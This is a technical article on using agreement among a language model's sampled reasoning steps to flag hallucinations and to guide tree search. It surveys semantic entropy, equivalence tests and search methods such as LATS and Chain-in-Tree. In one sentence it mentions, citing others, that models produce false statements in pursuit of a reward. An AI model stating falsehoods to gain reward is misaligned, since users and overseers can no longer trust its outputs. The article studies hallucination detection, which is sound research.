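# Agreement among sampled reasoning branches as a signal of hallucination in language-model search

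## Sampling, branching and hallucination in language-model search

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a question takes several steps to answer, a second program can have the model write several candidates for each step, follow the promising ones and drop the rest. This is called language-model search, and its weakness is that models write false steps as fluently as true ones. Comparing the candidates can help flag false steps and takes little extra computation. A step that the model produces on nearly every attempt is more likely to be sound than one that appears only once. Researchers have used this agreement among samples to pick answers since 2022 and to steer searches since 2023. It often works, but it can miss an error that the model makes on every attempt.

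### Sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why two runs on the same question can give different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an example of how the probabilities can vary. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions the footballer many times puts most of the probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many continuations, and the one the program picks may well be false.

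Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two tokens, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same at T = 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same text and there is nothing useful to compare. Manakul and colleagues therefore generated the answer they wanted to check at temperature 0 and the 20 comparison samples at temperature 1. Samples from the same model disagree more at a higher temperature, so a level of agreement means little unless the temperature is known.

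### From a chain of steps to a tree

Models do better on hard questions when the prompt has them write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A step is one unit of this written reasoning, such as a line of text, or one action, such as a call to a flight-booking service. The question and the steps already taken form the prefix, and the model samples the next step given that prefix. One sample per prefix yields a single chain. Several samples from the same prefix yield siblings, and sampling again after each sibling yields a tree with the question at its root. A branch is one path through that tree. Five siblings at each of six steps make 15,625 complete branches, so any practical search has to prune, which means it stops extending some branches.

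Beam search prunes on a fixed schedule. In the version that *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes, the program holds K partial branches, scores all of them after each step, keeps the best b and samples K/b continuations from each survivor, which brings the total back to K. With K = 8 and b = 2, it permanently discards six of the eight branches at every step. *PAC-CF* (2026) shows how this can fail in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, the step 8 ÷ 8 = 1 leaves 4, 7 and 1. Then 7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. In the example, this opening step gets the lowest score of three candidates, and neither of the other two can reach 24, so a beam that keeps the top two discards the only branch that can solve the puzzle.

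Monte Carlo tree search settles on a branch more slowly. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*), and each round has four phases. In selection, the program walks down from the root and at each prefix s takes the step a with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where Q is the current estimate of the reward that follows the step, N(s) counts visits to the prefix, N(s,a) counts how many of them took this step, and c sets the weight on exploring. In expansion, it samples new steps at the end of the path. In simulation, it continues from there until it reaches an answer, and in backpropagation it uses the resulting score to revise Q for every step on the path. Suppose c = 1 and the program has visited a prefix ten times. A step taken eight times, with Q = 0.7, comes to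 1.24. Its sibling, taken twice, with Q = 0.5, comes to 1.57 and gets the next visit. The program scores branches during backpropagation and need not drop any outright, since weak ones just stop receiving visits. Some variants add a hard cutoff, as in *LogicTrack* (2026), where a simulation ends as soon as a step scores below a set threshold.

Neither algorithm specifies where the score comes from. Many systems use a verifier, a model or program that judges a step without counting samples. Agreement can be used instead, and it needs no second model to judge correctness. A claim's agreement score is the share of samples that fall into its meaning group, so if seven of ten siblings make the same claim in different words, it scores 0.7.

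### Errors that move and errors that stay

In a search, a hallucination is a step that states an invented fact or draws a conclusion that its prefix does not support. Resampling exposes only some of these errors, which have quite different causes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random picks. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib, with identical instructions each time, sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

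Resampling does not detect systematic errors, because the model repeats them when the seed changes. The training text may repeat a common misconception, or the model may have learned a way of reasoning that is faulty or fails in a new setting. Farquhar and colleagues also count false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward as systematic errors.

The evidence on what share of errors is arbitrary is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues compared their resampling method with a detector trained on labelled right and wrong answers, which could in principle catch errors of any kind. Resampling still did better, and they infer that confabulations were a main category of errors. That seems a fair inference for the models in that comparison (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral), but it is weaker support for claims about current models.

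### The consistency hypothesis

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, explained why correct reasoning should recur. A hard problem usually has many routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. In their example, a word problem about selling eggs, two of three sampled chains reach the correct $18 by different routes, and the third makes a mistake partway and gets a different answer.

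If a model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers, a vote among its samples can pick the right answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose the other 70% is divided evenly among ten wrong answers. In 40 samples, the right answer then appears about 12 times and each wrong one about 3 times. But if a single wrong answer has 40% of the probability, it appears about 16 times and wins. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that drawing more samples makes this worse, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong.

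So agreement measures how stable the model's output is. It is evidence of truth only insofar as wrong outputs are less stable than right ones, and that is an empirical matter which can differ from task to task. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, gave the assumption its name and turned it into three statements that one can test. Each starts from the similarity between pairs of samples, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares two averages:

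- Sim-Correct: a correct sample resembles the other correct samples more than an incorrect sample does.
- Sim-Separate: correct samples resemble one another more than incorrect samples resemble one another.
- Sim-Any: a correct sample resembles all the other samples, right and wrong together, more than an incorrect sample does.

Only Sim-Any is directly useful in a search, because the program does not know which samples are correct. Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets of question answering, summarization and database queries, and found that the hypothesis commonly held. They warn that a difference in averages over a whole dataset can be reliable but of little help in judging a single question, which is what these methods have to do. The warning also applies to pruning, because a pruning rule has to judge one prefix at a time.

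The hypothesis requires that a step can go wrong in several different ways. A step that answers a yes-or-no question can go wrong in only one, so any two wrong samples will match. There is also reason to think that newer models' errors vary less. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and switched only its reasoning mode. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on than with it off.

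The agreement signal also depends on correct steps recurring across samples, and they recur less reliably than correct final answers. A sum has one correct total, but there are often several good ways to start working it out. Farquhar and colleagues found the same difficulty with biographies. When a model rewrites the next sentence, one sample may turn to the person's family and another to their profession. The samples then disagree about the order of the facts, even though the facts may all be true. Pruning every step with low agreement would discard good steps in such cases.

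### From votes on answers to scores for steps

Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues built on their hypothesis, samples a set of reasoning chains and returns the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It works only when a program can match the answers against each other. Wang and colleagues noted that extending it to open-ended text would first require a good way to tell whether two samples agree or contradict each other.

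SelfCheckGPT offered several ways to measure agreement among samples, and used them to flag false statements instead of choosing an answer. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand for accuracy. They then compared each sentence with 20 further samples. In the variant that did best, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support gets 0.75. The method requires no database and no access to the model's internal probabilities. However, the test set favoured the method, because 73% of the sentences contained some inaccuracy.

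Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is zero. Farquhar acknowledged the method's limits in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

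By then, some methods already used agreement to guide the search itself. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) run Monte Carlo tree search over mathematics problems in which each step poses a sub-question. Their program samples several answers to the sub-question and uses the share of the most frequent one as part of the step's reward. In *ToolChain*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure agreement on actions instead. They sample k candidates for the next action, merge those that mean the same and score each by how often it occurs. A rare action adds to its branch's penalty, and the search leaves branches with high penalties unexpanded. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) combines an agreement score with the model's own rating of the branch. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*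 (2026) uses agreement in training, rewarding each reasoning step according to how well other sampled runs support it.

Explicit trees are not always worth building. *HyPER* (2026) includes a small test on a Qwen3 model already trained in long reasoning, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Tree search scored 80.0% with 8 branches and 83.3% with 16, and the higher score matched plain self-consistency at comparable compute. The set has 30 problems, so the two scores differ by one problem. The test shows no visible gain from tree search, but it doesn't prove harm. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, finds search most effective where something reliable can check the final answer, such as unit tests for code, and marginally useful for open-ended writing.

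### AUROC

To compare warning signals, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct steps have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong steps have 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong step, the correct step scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the *Nature* study.

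AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 5/6. For the same reason, it does not determine where to prune. A rule that drops every step below 0.5 would remove one wrong step and one correct step here, and keep the wrong step that scores 0.6.

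## Deciding when two sampled steps agree

To compute an agreement score, a program needs a test for whether two steps mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) split such methods into a comparison, which scores how far two samples give the same answer, and a summary, which combines the pairwise scores into one number. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on the summary and reused models built for other tasks to do the comparison, and that the comparison is now the weak point.

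In an invented example, a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A program samples eight candidate next steps, all worded differently. Five divide 40 by 0.8 and get 50, which is correct. Two add 20% to 40 and get 48, and one gives 60.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways a comparison can go wrong. It can treat steps with the same meaning as different, which makes agreement look too low, or treat steps with different meanings as the same, which makes agreement look too high. In a search, the first error can cause a sound branch to be pruned, and the second can keep an invented step because sound steps are counted as agreeing with it.

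### What to compare

The easiest thing to compare is the intermediate result. A program can extract 50, 48 and 60 however the steps are worded, but it ignores the reasoning too. Suppose a ninth sample halves the 20 in "20%" to get 10, and adds that to 40. The reasoning is wrong, but the result is 50, so the program groups this step with the sound ones. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which two arithmetic errors cancel out and leave a correct answer. Some steps, such as "Let x be the original price", have no result to compare.

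Comparing whole steps keeps the reasoning, but one step often contains several claims. For example, one sampled step might contain only the claim that a shirt cost $50, while another also contains the claim that the customer saved $10. The two steps agree about the price, but a strict test of equal meaning treats them as different because the second contains an extra claim.

A third option is to break each step into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing, and measure how much the two sets overlap. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) divides the number of claims that two samples share by the number of distinct claims across both. The two shirt steps share one claim out of two, so their agreement is 0.5. Shukla and colleagues also account for order by aligning the two sequences of claims and adding a penalty of 1 for each unmatched claim. They have described the design and a planned study but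 have not yet reported results.

Comparing claims takes more work. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model list the claims in a passage and write six questions that each claim might answer. The original model then answered each question three times, giving 18 extra answers per claim, and the program compared those answers with the claim. Farquhar and colleagues name the question-writing as the main source of error. But because every sample addresses the same question, a change of topic no longer looks like disagreement. The search that Hao and colleagues built doesn't need this question-writing step, since each of its steps already poses a sub-question.

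### Exact match and symbolic equality

The test that takes the least compute checks whether two strings are identical after some tidying, such as lowercasing and removing punctuation. It rarely treats different answers as the same, though it can if "50" is a price in one step and a percentage in another. More often, it separates answers that agree, counting "$50", "50 dollars" and "fifty" as three answers.

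For short answers, judging meaning rather than exact wording may matter less than one would expect. *Anchor and Check* (2026) first used exact match on two sets of factual questions, then repeated the work with a small model that judges meaning. The switch lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. In an audit of 200 pairs that the model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. The paper limits the result to that one model, but it suggests that a more sophisticated test can do more harm by merging answers that differ than it prevents by no longer splitting answers that agree.

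Symbolic equality goes a little further by using an algebra program to parse both expressions and check whether they have the same value, so 40/0.8, 40 ÷ (4/5) and 50 all match. It fails on steps the program can't parse, and it matches different quantities that happen to be equal. If the program drops units, it also matches $50 with 50%. Shukla and colleagues therefore put numbers, units and variable names into a standard form before comparing steps. They use symbolic equality for claims that a program can compute and a language-based test for the rest. Li (2025) points out in *Chain-in-Tree* that simple rules are enough when the possible moves are fixed, as in a board game.

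### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely those directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. A program merges two steps if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The test takes little compute because the model processes each step only once and comparing vectors is simple arithmetic, and several search programs use it. *Chopping Trees* (2025) groups sibling steps this way, and *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) trains the embedding model further to improve the groups.

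Ordinary embeddings mostly capture a text's topic. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact, for instance replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Over 1,000 such pairs, the contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91. The same embedding model gave an average of only 0.36 when one text was a full sentence and the other was the bare answer it contained, such as "Paris". Because the contradictory pairs score higher on average than the matching ones, no threshold can both merge the matching pairs and separate the contradictory ones.

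Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and with four-digit whole numbers the models did no better than guessing. This test compares answers with a question, not with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about sibling steps. But steps such as "the original price was $50" and "the original price was $48" also differ only in a number, and I would not trust an embedding to distinguish them.

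The threshold also changes the number of groups. *MedCoast* (2026) merges similar steps from 600 reasoning chains into one tree, which had on average about 1,532 nodes at a threshold of 0.75, 1,924 at 0.80 and 2,402 at 0.85. The paper describes the tree's overall structure as not very sensitive to this choice, but an agreement score depends heavily on the number of groups, which grew by more than half over this range.

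Training an embedding model to judge agreement helps. Hoche and colleagues gave theirs the question along with each answer, and trained it to place two correct answers close together and a wrong answer to the same question farther away. Similarity between contradictory answers fell from 0.91 to an average of 0.45. That is just below the cut-off of 0.5, so some contradictory pairs probably still get grouped together. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 improved the resulting signal. Two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France score 0.98, as they should, because the comparison is meant to detect sameness, not truth. The tests covered short factual answers and questions about images, not reasoning steps.

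### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference models, which are fairly small, label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues merge two answers only if each entails the other. One direction isn't enough, because "the shirt cost $50 before the discount" entails "the shirt had a discount", but the second doesn't entail the first. The question has to accompany each answer, since "Paris" by itself entails nothing about France. For sibling steps, the shared prefix can provide this context. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) uses two-way entailment to group sibling steps during a tree search.

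To save time, Farquhar's program compares each new sample with only the first member of each existing group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which an inference model does not guarantee. Suppose A and C do not match. If A comes first, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, but if B comes first, all three go into one group. The same samples can get different agreement scores depending on their order.

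Two-way entailment tends to split answers that differ in how much detail they give. In one case from the *Nature* study, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. When Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, the average entailment score was only 0.29 out of 1.

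*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit in which the groups were 94% accurate on short answers. Most of the errors were wordy refusals that the model had failed to group together. This result is more encouraging than Hoche and colleagues', but the two are compatible because Hoche's team deliberately chose pairs of very unequal length. Reasoning steps also vary in length and detail, so accuracy on them may be below 94%.

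Answers that differ can also be wrongly merged. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3 was asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake. It answered "Rachel, NV" to one prompt and "Las Vegas, Nevada" to another, and the inference model scored the two as consistent. The problem is much worse for code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), entailment put all the sampled programs into a single group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, which left little disagreement to measure. Grouping the programs by what they do separated them.

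For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, 1998 would match 1 October 1998. A vague step such as "the original price was above $40" would also match both $50 and $48.

Checking entailment is slower than comparing embeddings because the model has to read the samples in pairs. Eight samples form 28 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair has to be checked in both directions. With twenty answers per question, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the entailment methods and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their trained embedding model, excluding the time to generate the answers.

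### Asking a language model

The most flexible test, and usually the one that takes the most compute, is to show a general-purpose language model the question and two steps and ask whether the steps are equivalent. The model can also group a whole set of candidates in one call. Li tries both this and pairwise judgments.

Which steps it merges depends partly on how the prompt defines "equivalent". If steps only need to reach the same result, it merges the nonsense route to 50 with the sound ones. If they must also use the same reasoning, it may separate dividing 40 by 0.8 from solving 0.8x = 40, though both are correct and amount to the same calculation.

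A larger model is not reliably better at grouping answers. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, where its judgments agreed well with human raters, but a small inference model worked better for the biographies. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups made by each kind of model with groups made by a human. The language model did better on some measures and the inference model on others. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites an accuracy of about 94% for grouping by language model, but the figure appears to come from the audit described above, which graded an inference model's groups.

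A program can also start with a test that takes little compute, then check the results with one that takes more. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) groups steps whose embeddings have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.55, then has a language model check that each group's members are equivalent. A low threshold makes sense here because the check can split a bad group, but it can't reunite steps that the embeddings separated if it only compares steps within a group.

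### From groups to a number

For the shirt, any test that works gives three groups:

| Step | Result | Samples | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Divide 40 by 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Add 20% to 40 | 48 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Other | 60 | 1 | 0.125 |

Each step's agreement score is the share of its group. A program may also want one number for the whole set of siblings, to show how unsettled the model's output is at that prefix. The simplest is the largest-group share. With N samples in groups $C_1, \ldots, C_K$, it is

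$$r = \max_k \frac{|C_k|}{N},$$

which is 0.625 here. It ignores how the remaining samples divide. Groups of 5 and 3 give the same value as groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1.

Semantic entropy takes every group into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

In the version based on counts, $p_k$ is the group's share, $|C_k|/N$. The three shirt groups contribute 0.294, 0.347 and 0.260, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for eight samples is ln 8, or about 2.08, reached when no two agree. Cherif divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.43 for the shirt.

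The original version weights samples by probability instead of counting them equally. It adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the sequences in each group, adjusts for length, and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting performs about as well, and it works even when the provider does not reveal probabilities.

Mean pairwise dispersion needs no groups. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of samples i and j, from 0 to 1, then

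$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}.$$

If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the five steps that give 50 form 10 matching pairs and the two that give 48 form one. So 11 of the 28 pairs match, and D is 17/28, or about 0.61. The formula also accepts partial similarity, such as an overlap of claims, in which case the program doesn't need a cut-off for merging.

Errors in the comparison can affect the result more than the choice between these formulas does, even when the model's samples are identical. If the test splits the five correct steps into groups of three and two, the largest share falls from 0.625 to 0.375 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.32. If it merges 48 with 50, the share rises to 0.875 and the entropy drops to 0.38.

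### When many different steps are valid

Counting exact matches works poorly when there are many good ways to proceed. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) studied models that act step by step, by writing Bash commands, shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) or doing chores in a text-based household (ALFWorld). With five samples per Bash task, exact matching produced no single majority command 86% of the time. Some of these failures occur because exact matching treats equivalent commands, such as `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl`, as different. A better equivalence test would fix that, but it would not help when two valid commands do different things.

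Their method, Soft Self-Consistency, replaces the count with a continuous score based on the probabilities of an action's tokens, and the program picks the action with the highest score. They used the mean probability for Bash and ALFWorld and the minimum for WebShop. This choice can change which action is picked. In an invented example, one action has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The program would pick the first action by mean (0.70 against 0.67) but the second by minimum (0.6 against 0.3).

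With ten samples from CodeLlama-34B, replacing exact voting with the new score raised the success rate from 28.7% to 30.0% on Bash, from 18.0% to 24.6% on WebShop, and from 20.5% to 25.2% on ALFWorld. These are averages over three runs, and the 1.3-point gain on Bash is smaller than the variation between runs. On WebShop and ALFWorld, the new score did better with five samples than voting did with ten. When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, a smaller open model can do the scoring.

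However, the score now measures the probability the model assigns to one particular wording rather than agreement, so a sound action in an unusual form can score badly. Hoche and colleagues reduce a similar problem in another token-based measure by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, which raised that measure's average AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678. Soft Self-Consistency was a method for choosing actions that succeed, and its experiments did not test whether a low score identifies an invented step.

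## Using agreement to keep, merge or drop branches

In the shirt example, five of the eight sampled steps give $50, two give $48 and one gives $60. A search program can use that repetition in three ways. It can raise the value of the repeated step, assuming that a step the model keeps producing is more likely to be right. It can continue with that step alone, assuming that there is little to explore where most samples agree. Or it can delete the extra copies, assuming that they would all lead to the same answers.

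When sampled branches agree on a step, a search can raise the step's value, which sends more computation to it, or delete the duplicate copies, which sends less. Raising the value, or continuing without branching, makes sense only if agreement is evidence that the step is sound. Deleting copies requires only that they be redundant, which they are whether the step is right or wrong.

### Raising the value of a repeated step

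*PATHFINDER* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), an early system, uses agreement only after the search has ended. The model LLaMA-7B builds a tree of reasoning steps, and a program scores each step by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, adjusting for length, and drops the lowest-scoring branches. The program also makes the model rewrite any step that repeats or contradicts earlier text, and drops the branch after two failed attempts. It then picks the finished chain that shares the most three-word sequences with the others.

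Shared wording is a weak test of agreement. "The original price was 50" and "the original price was 48" each contain three sequences of three words, and two of these are the same even though the prices differ. Longer chains also have an advantage because they contain more sequences to share. PathFinder, which selects chains by shared sequences, scored 50.0% on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, while self-consistency, which counts matching answers, scored 46.9% with 16 chains. PathFinder did worse than self-consistency on GSM8K (11.3% against 15.3%) and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (59.0% against 64.8%).

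The method in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, known as LATS, uses agreement during the search. The program samples several actions from a prefix, carries them out and gives each resulting state s the value

$$V(s) = \lambda \cdot LM(s) + (1-\lambda) \cdot SC(s).$$

LM(s) is the model's own rating of the branch so far, including whatever the environment sent back. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which rewards actions that the model samples repeatedly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the model rates the three shirt steps 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, and SC is each group's share:

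| Result | Share | Model's rating | V at λ = 0.5 | V at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.613 | 0.605 |
| 48 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.770 |
| 60 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.213 | 0.265 |

At λ = 0.5, the majority step ranks first, which is correct here. Above about 0.56, the wrong minority step ranks first, including at λ = 0.8. The LATS experiments used 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and 0.8 for programming and online shopping. The paper calls λ the self-consistency weight, but its formula multiplies the model's rating by λ, so at 0.8 agreement gets only a fifth of the weight.

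It is hard to tell whether the agreement term helped. The main ablation, which removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, used 100 questions from HotPotQA that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The full system answered 63% correctly. Accuracy fell to 58% without the model's written reflections on failed attempts, to 42% with a simpler search algorithm, and to 37% without the model's rating. No version removed only the agreement term. On the Game of 24, LATS solved 44% of puzzles and the search by Hao and colleagues solved 40%. The paper credits the difference to a value function that includes agreement, but doesn't test that term separately.

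In the HotPotQA runs, the program also received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct, which most real searches lack. It could try up to 50 paths and stop at the first correct answer, so a poor value function could waste attempts but couldn't make it accept a wrong answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well agreement guides a search without that feedback.

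Later work on agents has tried to improve the formula's other term, the model's own score. The minority step wins at λ = 0.8 only because the model gives a wrong step 0.9, and *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes such overrating of mediocre or hallucinated steps as well documented. In its search, the model estimates how much value the latest step adds to the previous state. The program goes deeper if the step adds something and tries alternatives if it doesn't. *Agent Alpha* (2026) has the model judge all siblings together, because separate ratings lack a common scale. The model would then compare the $50 and $48 steps directly, but it could still prefer the wrong one if it misunderstands discounts.

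### Continuing without branching

Li's Chain-in-Tree method uses agreement to decide whether to branch. The program samples several candidate steps, groups them and computes the largest-group share. If the share is at least 0.5, the program keeps a single step. Otherwise it expands the prefix in the usual way. The shirt example has a share of 0.625, so the search would not branch. The threshold is fairly lenient, since an even split between two groups also passes. With three candidates, any matching pair is enough.

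Li tested the method in 14 settings, with 100 problems each from GSM8K and Math500, a harder set of mathematics problems. Twelve settings apply three arrangements of models to a beam search and a Monte Carlo tree search, on both sets of problems. The other two use the search by Hao and colleagues. One version of Chain-in-Tree has a model group all candidates in one call, and another has it compare them in pairs. A third does no counting and simply asks a model whether a single candidate needs alternatives. These are the results for beam search when Qwen3-32B did all the work:

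| Rule | Time saved, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Time saved, Math500 | Accuracy, Math500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always branch | – | 98% | – | 87% |
| Group in one call | 16% | 96% | 33% | 89% |
| Compare in pairs | 44% | 96% | 71% | 84% |
| Ask about one step | 77% | 97% | 78% | 86% |

Each percentage point of accuracy is one problem, so most of these differences mean little. A single chain without search scored 96% on GSM8K, so search could add at most four points there.

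Counting how many samples agree saves less time than asking the model directly about a step, which needs only one sample. To count agreement, the program must first generate the samples, and by default it draws as many as it would for ordinary branching. It saves time later because it has fewer branches to extend.

The savings were also less dependable. Grouping in one call made the search less efficient in 4 of the 14 settings, and comparing in pairs did so in 1. All of these cases involved beam search with the smaller LLaMA3-8B writing the steps. In the worst case, on Math500, total time rose by 63%. The increase came from a minority of problems that produced unusually deep or wide trees, and the method still reduced model calls on 73% of the problems. Li's count of four leaves out Monte Carlo tree search on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, where grouping in one call cut the time spent writing steps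 by 34% but the extra calls for grouping raised total time by 12%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the model that did the grouping. With LLaMA3-8B writing the steps, ordinary beam search solved 79% of the GSM8K problems. When the same model also compared the steps in pairs, accuracy fell to 64%, below the 68% it reached with a single chain. When Qwen3-32B took over only the comparisons, accuracy rose to 76%. Li suggests that the weak model overestimates agreement, so the program stops exploring too early. Pairwise comparison can make this worse, because one mistaken match joins two whole groups. In the shirt example, a single wrong match between a $50 step and a $48 step would put all seven steps in one group.

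A strong grouping model does not always prevent the loss. When Qwen3-32B did the grouping in the search by Hao and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61% to 48% with one-call grouping and to 46% with pairs. On Math500, it rose from 18% to 27% and 21%, respectively. Shifts of a few problems in a hundred could be chance, but drops of 13 and 15 are harder to attribute to it. The evidence supports Chain-in-Tree as a way to save computation when the grouping is good, but it doesn't show that a majority among a few siblings makes exploring unnecessary.

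SEAG, the method in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, applies the same idea to a whole question. It samples ten complete reasoning chains and computes the entropy of their final answers. SEAG returns the majority answer if the entropy is low and starts a tree search otherwise. On ARC, a set of school science questions, about 67% of questions were answered by majority vote, in roughly 14 seconds on average. The rest went on to the tree search and took about 90 seconds.

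Using entropy to choose between voting and tree search seems sensible. In the paper's analysis, voting was highly accurate on low-entropy questions, and tree search did better on high-entropy ones. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, SEAG answered 86.0% of questions correctly with about 42 model calls per question, compared with 82.5% and 128 calls for the search by Hao and colleagues. However, plain self-consistency scored 84.5% with only 10 calls, so SEAG answered just six more of the 400 test questions correctly while using about four times as many calls.

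### Treating repeats as duplicates

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, use agreement to decide how many steps to extend and a separate value function to choose which ones. The value function is either the average log-probability of the branch's tokens or the score of a process reward model, a model trained to rate individual reasoning steps. At each prefix, their method, Uncertainty-Aware Allocation, computes the siblings' mean pairwise dispersion (D in the previous section), using the cosine similarity of their embeddings to compare them. This adds almost no computation because the program takes each embedding from the model's internal state at the last token of the step.

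The program then rescales the dispersions of the prefixes it is comparing so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For example, dispersions of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 become 0, 0.375 and 1. With the paper's threshold of 0.5, the first two prefixes count as redundant. Because the scale is relative, the least varied prefix always counts as redundant, however varied its siblings are in absolute terms.

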